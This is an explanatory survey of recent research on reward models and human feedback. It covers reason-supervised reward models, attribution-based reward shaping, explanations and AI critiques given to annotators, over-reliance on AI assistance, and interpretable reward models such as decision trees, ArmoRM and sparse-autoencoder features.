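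Written reasons can also train a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before its verdict. According to *R-Align* (2026), preference labels supervise only the verdict, not the reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task to write advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human expert preferred answer B because answer A was too long and left out the name. OpenAI's model o3-mini also chose B, but because B included a statement that it kept to the limit and used emoji. The model found none of the expert's four points.

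Wang and colleagues used reasons from HelpSteer3, a public collection with written comments by professional annotators. (*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes the collection of the choices. Three to five people judged each pair independently, and the companies Scale AI and Translated recruited them.) A language model split each comment into separate points, and another matched them with the reward model's own points. The reward for an assessment was

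reward = AP × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0)

AP stands for average precision, which is higher when the matching points come early in the list. For example, suppose a human gave four points, and the reward model's first and third points match two of them. Precision is 1/1 at the first point and 2/3 at the third. AP is the sum of these divided by the four human points, which is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42.

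On two benchmarks, a reward model with 30 billion parameters averaged 84.6% when its training reward counted both reasons and verdicts, and 80.3% when it counted only verdicts. A policy trained with the first reward model also did better on creative writing, scoring 69.08% compared with 62.00% for the verdict-only version. Training on verdicts alone lowered the share of the human annotators' points that the model found from 25% to 21%, while training with reasons raised it to 37%. On creative writing assessed by a separate group of annotators, the share rose only from 24% to 25%, so the model had mostly learned to give the kind of reasons found in HelpSteer3. Training on reasons without verdicts failed because the model's verdicts no longer agreed with its reasons.

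Professional comments are expensive, so several recent projects have a language model write the reasons instead. In *RationalRewards* (2026), which deals with images, a model is given the option people preferred and writes an explanation. A filter keeps the explanations from which the choice can be predicted, about 72% of them. *RightDiff* (2026) uses preference pairs, including the HelpSteer3 collection, but a large Qwen model writes the assessments used for training. Assessments are discarded if their verdict contradicts the label or they quote text that isn't in the answer. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar filter to the verdicts. In *Judging the Justification* (2026), Sun, Bai and colleagues train a reward model without giving it explanations to imitate. They sample several assessments with the same correct verdict, check whether each one is valid and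 supports the verdict, and train the model to prefer the better-justified ones.

These checks can remove contradictions and invented quotations, but they can't recover the annotator's actual reason. In the example with A and B, a model shown the annotator's choice could write "because of A" or "because of B", and either reason would predict the choice correctly. Any information the reason adds to the choice comes from the model. It may still be useful, such as when the model has more information about the subject than the annotator, but it isn't further evidence of what people want.

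### Rewards from the reward model's own attributions

An attribution can also serve as a training signal without any new human input. The reward model normally scores a language model's answer only after the last token (a word or part of a word), so trial and error is needed to determine which of several hundred tokens were responsible for the score. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use SHAP, LIME or both to explain the reward model, then use the explanations to distribute the score over the tokens.

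They illustrate the attribution with the sentence "I like apples" and a score of 2.1. The reward model scores the sentence with different words masked, and the resulting Shapley values are 0.32 for "I", 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples". The method then applies a softmax function, which turns these values into positive shares that add up to 1, here 0.21, 0.29 and 0.50. The new reward is

r′ = w1 × share × r + w2 × r

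where r is the original score, the second part stays on the last token, and w1 and w2 add up to 1. With a w1 of 0.8, "I" gets 0.36, "like" gets 0.48 and "apples" gets 1.26. The total is still 2.1. One side effect of the softmax is that a word with a negative attribution still receives a small positive reward if the total score is positive.

Because the total reward never changes, the best possible policy doesn't change either. Koo and colleagues prove this formally. The method may therefore help the policy learn faster, or find a better solution within a limited training time, but it can't fix the reward model. If the reward model mostly rewards length, the best policy will still write responses that are too long.

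The weights are the object of a two-level optimisation. On the lower level, ordinary RLHF trains the policy with given weights, including the usual penalty for moving too far from the original language model. On the upper level, the program looks for the weights that lead to the best policy:

choose w to maximise the validation score of π*(w), where π*(w) is the policy trained with r′

Trying every possible w would take far too long, so the upper level uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the most promising weights to try next. The search ran 25 trials, each with only 80 training examples. The first five spread the weights evenly to provide initial data for the statistical model. Each trial continued from the best policy so far, and a full training run with the best weights followed.

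The table gives results on two prompt sets. The score is the reward model's average output. The win rate, corrected for answer length, is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answer over one from the language model before RLHF.

| Reward given to tokens | HH-RLHF: score | HH-RLHF: win rate | UltraFeedback: score | UltraFeedback: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
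| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP, fixed weights | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME, fixed weights | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, optimised | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, optimised | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

SHAP and LIME did best when combined using optimised weights. Adding attention (the reward model's internal weighting of the tokens) made the result worse, even though the program could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues take this as a sign that 25 trials were too few for so many weights. With fixed weights, SHAP improved the win rate on one collection and lowered it on the other. The win rates are the more independent measure because the upper level selects weights by the reward model's own score, although another language model, not people, judged the wins.

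### Is the stated reason the real one?

Methods that use human reasons assume that an annotator's stated reason decided the choice. But an annotator might choose the padded answer about boiling water because it sounds friendly, then write that it is more thorough. A reward model trained on such comments would learn to give respectable justifications for choices that people made for other reasons.

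There is little direct evidence on how often this happens or how much harm it does. In the simulations, programs marked the regions, time steps and features, so none of the marks were made-up excuses. Karalus tested five kinds of annotator error from B-Pref, and the marks still helped or at least did no harm. But these errors affect the choices, and Karalus describes no test with wrong marks. The people in Peng and colleagues' study knew exactly why one mushroom was better because they had calculated it.

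CH-Wang and colleagues had all four annotators mark the same 100 items. The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), but hardly at all on the exact passages and the reasons for marking them. CH-Wang and colleagues don't consider these differences in marking a real disagreement, because nobody had to mark everything and annotators might accept many of each other's marks.

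That is a sensible reading, but it creates a problem for the other methods. EXPAND blurs whatever the annotator didn't mark, and Peng and colleagues swap whatever the annotator didn't mention. Both assume that anything the annotator left out doesn't matter. If the forager names colour but forgets that smell also mattered, 16 of the 31 extra pairs swap the smells, and some of them may now have the wrong label, so an honest but incomplete reason can introduce more errors than a single wrong choice.

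Other designs limit the damage. Karalus weights the marks less than the choices and softens them so that the reward model doesn't have to match them exactly. Wang and colleagues give credit for a reason only if the verdict is correct. They found that training on human reasons improved accuracy on benchmarks from other sources, which suggests that the reasons contain useful information whether or not they describe what went on in the annotator's mind. They also cite earlier findings that people judge more carefully when they have to give reasons, which would mean that the reason partly shapes the choice.

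A direct test would change the feature the annotator named, leave the rest of the pair as it was, and ask the annotator to choose again. If the annotator said "because of A" and still makes the same choice when A is equal in both segments, something else must have influenced the choice. None of these experiments included such a test.

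## Do explanations help people give better preferences?

A mushroom forager who forgets to mention smell gives the training program an incomplete reason. The program could try to prevent this by pointing out smell before the forager chooses. Merker, Walker and Bobu tried this with a robot arm in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). Before a series of comparisons, a message names the feature the robot is unsure about and asks the person to concentrate on it. Few experiments test explanations for annotators on real people, and the experiments by Chouliaras and colleagues did not test them that way.

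### Finding out what the robot doesn't know

Suppose a robot arm learns from ten demonstrations to carry a mug of coffee across a table. The demonstrator always keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person at the table. The demonstrations are then a good guide to how far the mug should stay from the laptop but a poor guide to how far it should stay from the person.

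As in the mushroom study, the reward is a weighted sum of features. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and updates it after every answer. In standard active learning, where the program chooses its own questions, this distribution starts with what the demonstrations suggested, so the first few questions go towards correcting the demonstrator's mistakes.

Merker and colleagues sort the features into three groups before the robot asks any questions, using the method from their earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). A variance check separates the features that the demonstrator taught well from those that are relevant but underspecified. A language model, GPT-5.2, identifies the irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table. The program queries it ten times about each feature and uses the majority answer.

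The robot's prior, its starting distribution over feature weights, then changes according to the type of feature. For well-taught features, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations. For underspecified features, it discards that information and treats all possible weights as equally likely. For irrelevant features, it assumes a weight close to zero, with more certainty the more often the language model labeled the feature irrelevant. Merker and colleagues call the result the informed prior.

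### From the message to the formula

If the distance to the person is underspecified, the message explains that the robot is uncertain about this distance and asks the annotator to focus on it. The robot then assumes that the annotator does so. This assumption enters the Bradley–Terry formula through an attention weight β for each feature:

P(A over B) = exp(Σ β_i w_i φ_i(A)) / [exp(Σ β_i w_i φ_i(A)) + exp(Σ β_i w_i φ_i(B))]

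Here φ_i(A) is the total of feature i along movement A, and w_i is the feature's weight in the reward. Without a message, every feature has the same positive attention weight, and setting that weight to 1 gives the ordinary formula. With a message, the underspecified features keep their attention weight and all the others get zero, so the robot ignores those others when it interprets the answer.

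The robot picks each pair by information gain, which is how much it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. It draws many candidate sets of weights from the current distribution and looks for a pair on which they make confident but conflicting predictions. For example, if there are two equally likely candidates, and one gives A a 90% chance of being preferred while the other gives it 10%, the answer provides about 0.53 bits of information. If both give A a 50% chance, the answer provides no information because it doesn't favour either candidate. Under the informed prior, the candidates differ mainly in their weights for the underspecified features, so the robot tends to choose pairs that differ in those features.

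### Results with a simulated person

Merker and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, on the coffee task and on one where the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. Each task had four relevant features and four distractors. They tried every way of leaving one or two relevant features underspecified, 20 in all, and ran each five times. They measured the true reward of the 20 movements with the highest learned reward.

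The informed prior beat standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions on the stove task, when both the distance to the person and the direction of the utensil's tip were underspecified.

None of these gains came from the message. Adding it to the informed prior made little difference when two features were underspecified. When only one was, the results peaked after a few questions and then declined. With the standard prior, the message led to worse results in the long run. Answers about a single feature don't show how to balance it against the others, so the robot gradually gave the named feature too much weight.

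The simulated person also had little to gain from a reminder. Even without the message, it gave every feature its true weight, which real people find difficult.

### Results with twelve people

Twelve people, average age 24, then took part in a study of the coffee task. Each completed four conditions: the standard and the informed prior, both with and without the message. Each condition had two tasks of 10 questions. In one task the distance to the laptop was underspecified, and in the other the distance to the person was. Each participant answered 80 questions in total, and the order of the conditions varied.

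A program, rather than the participants, supplied the same flawed demonstrations in every case. The researchers chose the goals and told participants that the robot should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. They showed participants three good movements at the start of each condition.

The researchers had six hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Outcome |
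|---|---|
| The informed prior improves the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Explanations improve the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Explanations make the questions easier to answer | Supported (p = 0.002) |
| Explanations make the purpose of the questions clearer | Supported (p = 0.026) |
| Explanations help people express what the robot needs to learn | Not supported (p = 0.113) |
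| People prefer having an explanation | Not supported (p = 0.231) |

The prior and the message helped about equally on their own, and the two together worked best. The message also lowered participants' reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a scale of 0 to 100. Even so, participants didn't clearly prefer it. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features personally.

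These are large effects for such a small study, and each person's results with the message could be compared with their results without it. But when the message appears, the robot also changes the attention weights, which affects how it interprets the answers and which pairs it chooses. No condition combined the message with the ordinary formula, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the participants' attention. The message also always named the right feature, because the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping. A robot that had to work out the grouping would sometimes direct people to the wrong feature.

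### When someone ignores the message

The attention weights can backfire. Suppose the true weights are 1 for distance to the person and 2 for distance to the laptop. (Merker and colleagues limit the overall size of the weights, but whole numbers make the arithmetic easier.) The robot knows the weight for the laptop distance and asks about the one for the person distance. Option A is better than option B by 1 on distance to the person and worse by 1 on distance to the laptop.

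Annotators who follow the message see only A's advantage of 1, so they choose A with a probability of 0.73. Annotators who ignore it also consider the laptop, which makes A's advantage 1 × 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, so they reject A with a probability of 0.73. Rejecting A is sensible because it is worse overall.

The robot, however, has set the laptop's attention weight to zero. If the attention weight for the person is 1 and the unknown reward weight is w, the robot calculates the probability of a rejection as

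P(A rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(w))

This is 0.27 if w is 1 and 0.73 if w is −1, so a single rejection makes −1 about 2.7 times as likely as the correct value. If the robot asks many such questions and the annotator keeps rejecting A 73% of the time, it settles on −1. It has then learned that distance from the person is undesirable, and it will carry hot coffee closer to people. The ordinary formula includes the laptop, so the same answers would have given w − 2 = −1, and therefore the correct weight of 1.

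The rule for choosing pairs doesn't prevent this, because it ignores differences in features with an attention weight of zero. Giving the laptop an attention weight of 0.5 would be a compromise. If the annotator ignored the message, the robot would then learn a weight of 0, which is less dangerous than −1. But if the annotator followed the message, the robot would learn a weight of 2, which is too high. Choosing only pairs that match on all the other features would avoid both errors, if enough such pairs exist. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the annotator's attention as the robot learns, but haven't tested this.

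### A map of the agent's behaviour

Annotators could also see much more than the name of one feature. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dashboard that shows all the recently recorded clips in a circular chart, with similar movements next to each other. Grey lines connect clips that the system suggests comparing because its reward models disagree about them, and coloured lines mark earlier comparisons. The annotator selects two groups of clips, removes any that don't fit, and chooses the better group. The program turns this choice into several preference labels, for example five pairs if the groups contain three and five clips.

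Unlike in the 2017 system, annotators can see why the program suggests a comparison. The dashboard leaves out the predicted rewards so that they don't influence the annotator's choice.

Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning tried the dashboard and an ordinary pairwise interface. They used each to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in seven three-minute rounds. The researchers varied the order of the interfaces and defined the goal as moving the robot to the right, with its height as a tiebreaker. They also asked participants to follow the dashboard's suggestions about two thirds of the time.

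The robots trained with the dashboard earned an average true reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for the pairwise interface, which gives the reported 60% improvement (60.9% before rounding down). The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training* describes performance as "up to 60% better", but the figure is the difference between the averages, not the largest improvement. The dashboard produced the better robot for only seven of the ten participants, and Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the difference is statistically significant.

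The paper's headline figure of 69.3% comes from a different experiment, with simulated annotators on six tasks. The simulated dashboard user chose groups by their true rewards, an advantage real people wouldn't have. When each method got the same number of preference labels, the dashboard's lead over pairwise comparison was no longer significant, so much of the benefit may come from collecting more labels.

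The human results also favour the dashboard. Participants produced about 381 labels each with it and 204 without it, an increase of 86.7%. The error rate, judged by the stated goal, was 10.8% with the dashboard and 12.8% without it. But labels from the same group comparison aren't independent judgements, and the study can't separate the benefit of seeing the whole map from that of judging several clips at once. Participants also found the dashboard harder to use, and the participant with the best results called it "more cognitively demanding".

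### Critiques of written answers

Annotators judging a language model's output may have to find an error in a long answer. A critique, a written list of possible flaws, can help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries. Annotators who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaws 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

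Most of the flaws that assisted annotators reported came from the model. They accepted about as many of the model's critiques as unaided annotators found flaws, which implies that they added only about half as many flaws themselves. The help seems to have partly replaced their own search. This could be a problem if the model's critiques miss something, and Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models leave some flaws they can detect out of their critiques.

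For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to find bugs in computer code. They gave its comments as a first draft to contractors from the pool that labelled data for ChatGPT. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that other contractors preferred the resulting critiques to those of unaided people more than 60% of the time.

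CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer nonexistent ones. They helped mainly by checking the model's claims.

An annotator who finds more flaws may still choose the worse answer, for example by rejecting a good one over a long list of trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on preferences. Contractors who compared several critiques of the same code agreed with each other more when they also saw a description of the known bug. The description was correct, but a wrong one might also have increased agreement.

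### When the help is wrong

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured this risk directly in *Human-AI Complementarity*. In this Google DeepMind study, people judged whether sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The most important results concern 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was low and only 60.5% of its verdicts were right.

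Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output or none of it. Only one form of help significantly improved accuracy. People who saw just the search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without help.

When the assistant was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts as well as the evidence did best, judging 86% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, despite warnings in several places in the interface that the output could be misleading. Overall, this help made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw only the evidence judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that may be due to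 chance.

Whether such over-reliance outweighs the benefit depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right 60.5% of the time, a loss of 23 percentage points on the sentences it gets wrong cancels a gain of 15 points on those it gets right. If it were right 90% of the time, people would benefit overall even if they misjudged every sentence it got wrong, but the assistant's verdicts alone would then be more accurate than people's judgements. Jain and colleagues therefore accept the assistant's verdict when it is confident and ask people about the other sentences. When people saw the evidence, this combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone.

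In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at checking facts, and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the full output, including the verdict and confidence level, now made them less accurate than having no help. A test with beginners may therefore overstate how much a tool will help annotators who use it for months.

### Attention or steering?

Jain and colleagues could detect over-reliance because they had reliable ratings of whether each sentence was accurate. Preferences often can't be checked against a reference like this. Both robot studies avoided the problem by assigning participants goals, so they measured how well people applied someone else's goals. If annotators choose by their own preferences and change their answer after seeing an explanation, they may have noticed an oversight or been persuaded to give up their own view.

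The difference may not always be clear even to the annotator. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often form a preference on the spot, using cues from the context. An explanation on the screen would be such a cue. Their evidence concerns inconsistent answers, not explanations. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

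Some researchers deliberately influence how people give preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that changed only the wording of the question to test whether people's answers would fit a chosen mathematical model of preference more closely. If this works, the reward model may learn more accurately from the labels, but the labels also depend more on the researchers' wording.

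The coffee message names a feature without recommending an option, but it can still reverse a label. In the laptop example, annotators who follow the message mostly choose A, even though they would reject it if they considered everything. The robot's modified formula accounts for this effect. But an ordinary reward model trained later on the same labels, with the laptop's weight fixed at 2, would give the distance to the person a weight of 3 instead of 1. Labels collected with explanations should therefore be stored with those explanations.

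Reading time also matters, much more for some tasks than for others. An explanation that takes ten seconds to read would at least triple the time for a comparison that normally takes three to five seconds. It would add little to the median of about 50 minutes that McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent on each critique. The coffee message also adds little time, since people read it once before ten questions.

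One precaution is to have annotators choose before they see the explanation and then let them revise their choice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI advice. Comparing the two choices would also show which labels the explanation changed, but annotators would have to make each choice twice.

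## Can a reward model be built so that its score can be read?

The coffee robot's reward is easy to read because it is a weighted sum of a few named features. Anyone can look up how much the distance to the laptop counts. But such sums are too simple for complex tasks, and the deep neural networks that can handle those tasks are too complex to read (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023, *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Researchers have tried four ways to make a reward model that is readable and can still handle complex tasks: decision trees, ratings of named attributes, sums of learned features, and reasons written before the score.

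### Growing a tree from preferences

A reward tree is a set of yes-or-no checks on measurements such as altitude. Every path through the checks ends in a leaf with a fixed reward. A tree for a jet that has to chase another jet might have three leaves:

- If the altitude is below 50, the reward is −3.0.
- Otherwise, if the other jet is more than 70 away, the reward is −1.0.
- Otherwise, the reward is −0.2.

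Suppose segment A has ten steps. The other jet is far away in four of them and near in five, and in the remaining step the pursuer drops below 50. A's score is 4 × (−1.0) + 5 × (−0.2) + 1 × (−3.0) = −8.0. In segment B, the other jet is far away for six steps and near for four, so B scores −6.8. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore gives B a 77% chance of being preferred. The tree also shows that A scored lower, despite being near the other jet for longer, because it lost 3.0 points in a single step. If that step had been near the other jet and above 50, A would have scored −5.2 and been more likely to be preferred than B.

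To grow such a tree, Bewley and colleagues first estimate a total reward for each recorded flight from the preference labels alone. The program picks the totals that make the labels most likely under the Bradley–Terry model, and then spreads each total evenly over the flight's steps. A flight with a total of −80 and 20 steps gets −4 per step. The reward of a leaf is the average of these values over all the steps that belong to it:

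r_leaf = Σ_i [ n_i × (g_i / T_i) ] / Σ_i n_i

Here g_i is the estimated total of flight i, T_i is its number of steps, and n_i is how many of those steps fall into the leaf. If the low-altitude leaf contains three steps from the flight above and three from a flight with a total of −40 over 20 steps, its reward is (3 × (−4) + 3 × (−2)) / 6 = −3.0.

The tree starts as a single leaf. The program tries every measurement at every threshold and adds the check that leads to the fewest wrongly predicted preferences. It continues until no single check helps or the tree has 100 leaves. Then it removes checks one at a time and keeps the version with the best balance between accuracy and small size. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) also tried choosing the checks by the usual Bradley–Terry loss, but this took much more computation and made the tree more likely to fit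 noise in the labels.

Training otherwise follows the 2017 loop. The agent flies, the annotator compares the new flight with some earlier ones, and the program grows a new tree from scratch. An earlier version extended the old tree instead, and poor early checks tended to remain in it.

### The aircraft-handling study

Bewley and colleagues wanted to capture the judgement of fast-jet pilots, who recognise good flying but can't always explain it. They used three simulated tasks: turning onto another jet's straight path and following it (Follow), chasing a jet that moves erratically (Chase), and approaching a runway (Land). Engineers helped them choose 30 measurements, such as distance, roll angle and g-force.

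No pilots gave preferences. Simulated annotators compared flights using formulas that the researchers had written, such as this one for Chase:

reward = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 × [altitude below 50])

The square bracket equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Each reward model learned from 1,000 labels on 200 flights, and the researchers ran every condition ten times.

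Regret here runs from 0, where the agent flies as well as one trained on the true formula, to 1, where it does no better than random. Median regret for the trees was 0.12 on Follow, 0.04 on Chase and 0.05 on Land, while the neural networks came close to 0 on all three. The trees did worst on Follow, which has the simplest formula, a weighted sum. The gap between trees and networks may therefore narrow as the true reward becomes more complicated, but three tasks are too few to tell. With fewer labels, or labels that contained errors, the gap usually stayed the same or narrowed.

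On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the labels better than the networks, but agents trained on the trees' rewards flew worse. One possible reason is that a tree's reward is constant within each leaf and jumps between leaves, so a slowly improving agent may receive no increase in reward.

Bewley and colleagues used the best Chase tree, which had 17 leaves, to explain a flight that went wrong. The reward rose over the first 16 steps as the jet came within 73 of its target, then fell sharply when the altitude dropped below 50. The tree had learned this threshold from the labels alone. Of 500 flights by agents trained with the tree, only eight went below 50.

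Reading the tree also revealed its mistakes. The ideal distance was 20, but the tree had no distance threshold below 43.3, so distance alone couldn't separate a jet at the ideal distance from one twice as far away. The tree also used some measurements that the true formula doesn't contain, which suggests causal confusion (rewarding something that only accompanies good behaviour). One leaf gave a high reward to a jet more than 73 away from its target. Bewley and colleagues traced this to a single step that had received credit for the rest of the eighth-best flight.

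An engineer can read the tree this way only because each check is about something they understand. They would learn little from the same tree if its checks compared the brightness of single pixels.

### Trees that work on pictures

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, let the tree learn its own checks from the picture. In the basic version, a check sends an input x to the left with the probability

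p(left) = σ(β × (w · x + b))

where w assigns a weight to every pixel, b is a constant, σ is the sigmoid function, and β controls how sharp the decision is. These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so ordinary neural-network training can adjust the whole tree at once, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

There are two ways to get a score from the finished tree. Suppose it has one check and two leaves, the left worth 1 and the right worth 0, and a picture goes left with a probability of 0.6. The soft score is the average of the leaf values weighted by probability, which is 0.6. The single-leaf score is the value of the most likely leaf, which is 1. A reader can trace the single-leaf score back to a few decisions, whereas the soft score depends on every leaf.

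Kalra and Brown tested both on CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole; on grids of handwritten digits, where each square is worth its digit's value; and on two Atari games. A program supplied the labels for CartPole and the digits. The Atari preferences came from an existing public collection.

| Task | Measure | Neural network | Tree, soft score | Tree, single leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
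| CartPole | True reward, out of 200 | 179.5 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Digits 0–3 | Share of the best possible return | 99.5% | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Digits 0–9 | Share of the best possible return | 97.7% | 97.3% | 92.9% |
| Breakout | Game score | 48.9 | 29.3 | 16.6 |
| Beam Rider | Game score | 254.9 | 94.9 | 64.1 |

The CartPole and Atari figures are averages over the middle half of the results, which reduces the effect of extreme runs. For the Atari games, the table gives the better of two training variants. The soft tree has the higher ordinary average in Breakout, at 83.5 compared with 58.3 for the network, but the tree's scores had a standard deviation of 130.9, so a few very good runs account for much of its lead.

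The trees became harder to read as the tasks became harder. The CartPole tree has three checks, and a heat map of each shows that they depend almost entirely on the pole's angle, even though the labels also depended on the cart's position. The heat maps for four digits show recognisable shapes, such as the vertical stroke that separates a 1 from a 2. The tree for ten digits has 15 checks, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how it sorted them. For Atari, they displayed the screens that each check sent most firmly to the left and to the right. The viewer has to guess how these screens differ, much as with OpenAI's reward bar.

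### Scores for named attributes

People can rate a written answer for qualities such as helpfulness. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 such ratings and combines them into one score.

They added a single linear layer to an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama-3, without changing the model itself. The layer learned to predict ratings from eight datasets. Ratings contain information that a preference label loses, since two answers rated 5 and 1 produce the same label as two rated 3 and 2.

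A smaller network reads only the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. This network learned from preference labels, with the Bradley–Terry loss. The score is

R = Σ_i g_i(prompt) × r_i(prompt, answer)

where r_i is the predicted rating for attribute i and g_i is its weight.

Suppose there are only two attributes, helpfulness and safety. Answer A has ratings of 4 and 2, and answer B has ratings of 3 and 5. If the prompt is about algebra, the weights might be 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety:

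A: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8

B: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2

For a prompt about mixing cleaning products, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7. If the two answers had the same ratings as before, A would get 2.6 and B would get 4.4. A reader can see that A wins the first comparison because it is more helpful and loses the second because it is less safe.

Most of the 19 ratings turned out to rise with the length of the answer. ArmoRM therefore corrects each of them before adding them up:

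r′_i = r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity

The developers set λ_i so that the corrected rating no longer correlates with verbosity in a reference collection. In the boiling-water example, the padded answer might have a helpfulness of 4.0 and a verbosity of 5, and the short one 3.5 and 1. With a λ of 0.2, the padded answer drops to 3.0 and the short one to 3.3, so the short one now ranks higher. But the correction is only right on average, because an answer that needs its length loses just as much as a padded one.

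ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must give the better of two answers the higher score. The opaque model it was built on scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from reasoning and difficult chat questions, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. This comparison is hardly a fair test of whether readability reduces accuracy, because ArmoRM was trained on detailed ratings as well as choices between answers.

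The 19 names also don't explain how the model produces each rating. "Helpfulness" names the rating that the layer learned to predict, but a helpfulness of 4 is as opaque as the single score of an ordinary reward model. The weights come from another neural network, whose output is also unexplained. Finding out how the model arrived at a rating requires other tools, such as *reward-lens* (2026), which tracks how ArmoRM's preference forms from layer to layer.

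### Finding features without naming them first

ArmoRM's developers needed a list of attributes and a large number of ratings. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. At each layer, a language model represents a text as several thousand numbers, its activations. A single one of these numbers usually plays a part in many unrelated things, so reading them one by one is of little use. The autoencoder rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. In one common version, the calculation is

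z = TopK(W_enc × (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec × z + b

Here x is the list of activations and z gives the strength of each feature. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The second line uses these few features to compute x̂, an approximation of x, and training reduces the squared difference between the two. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studies Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, uses a version without a fixed k that instead adds a penalty for the total strength of the features.

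The autoencoder can use only a few features for each text, so it does best when each one stands for something that many texts share. This is often something a person would recognise, such as computer code, but the training doesn't guarantee this because the loss measures only how well the features rebuild the activations.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built this into a reward model called SARM. They trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using 50 million pieces of web text. Then they removed all the later layers and calculated the score directly from the features:

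score = Σ_i z_i × w_i

The encoder stayed fixed while the weights w_i and the earlier layers learned from ordinary preference labels.

Zhang and colleagues publish some of the weights. A feature labelled "ethical considerations" has a weight of +0.000706, and one labelled "derogatory and offensive" has −0.000828. If an answer activated the first at 100 and the second at 50 (invented numbers), they would contribute +0.0706 and −0.0414, for a total of +0.0292.

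This breakdown is exact because the score is the sum of these terms. An autoencoder added to a finished reward function gives only an approximation. *IR³* (2026) uses an autoencoder this way, so it adds a training term to reduce the errors that would change the score.

An exact breakdown can still be too long to read. The largest SARM model has 65,536 features, and up to 192 can be active at once, so a complete explanation of one score could have 192 lines.

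### Who names the features, and who checks?

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to name SARM's features. They ran the finished reward model on preference data, gathered the texts that activated each feature, and had GPT-4o describe what the texts had in common. In the same prompt, they had it rate how consistent the texts were, from 1 to 5. They do not report having people check the names.

Some of the published examples don't match the names they are listed under. The examples for "ethical considerations" include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Those for "derogatory and offensive" include a fairly harmless joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. One sentence about reusable program code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". An auditor who relied on the names might conclude that SARM rewards ethical reflection when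 it partly rewards polite closing phrases.

A stricter check would test each feature's description on new texts. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) has a language model write a description from some examples, then predict which new texts activate the feature. A description that is too broad or too narrow leads to wrong predictions. In the SARM study, GPT-4o rated the same texts it had used to write the description.

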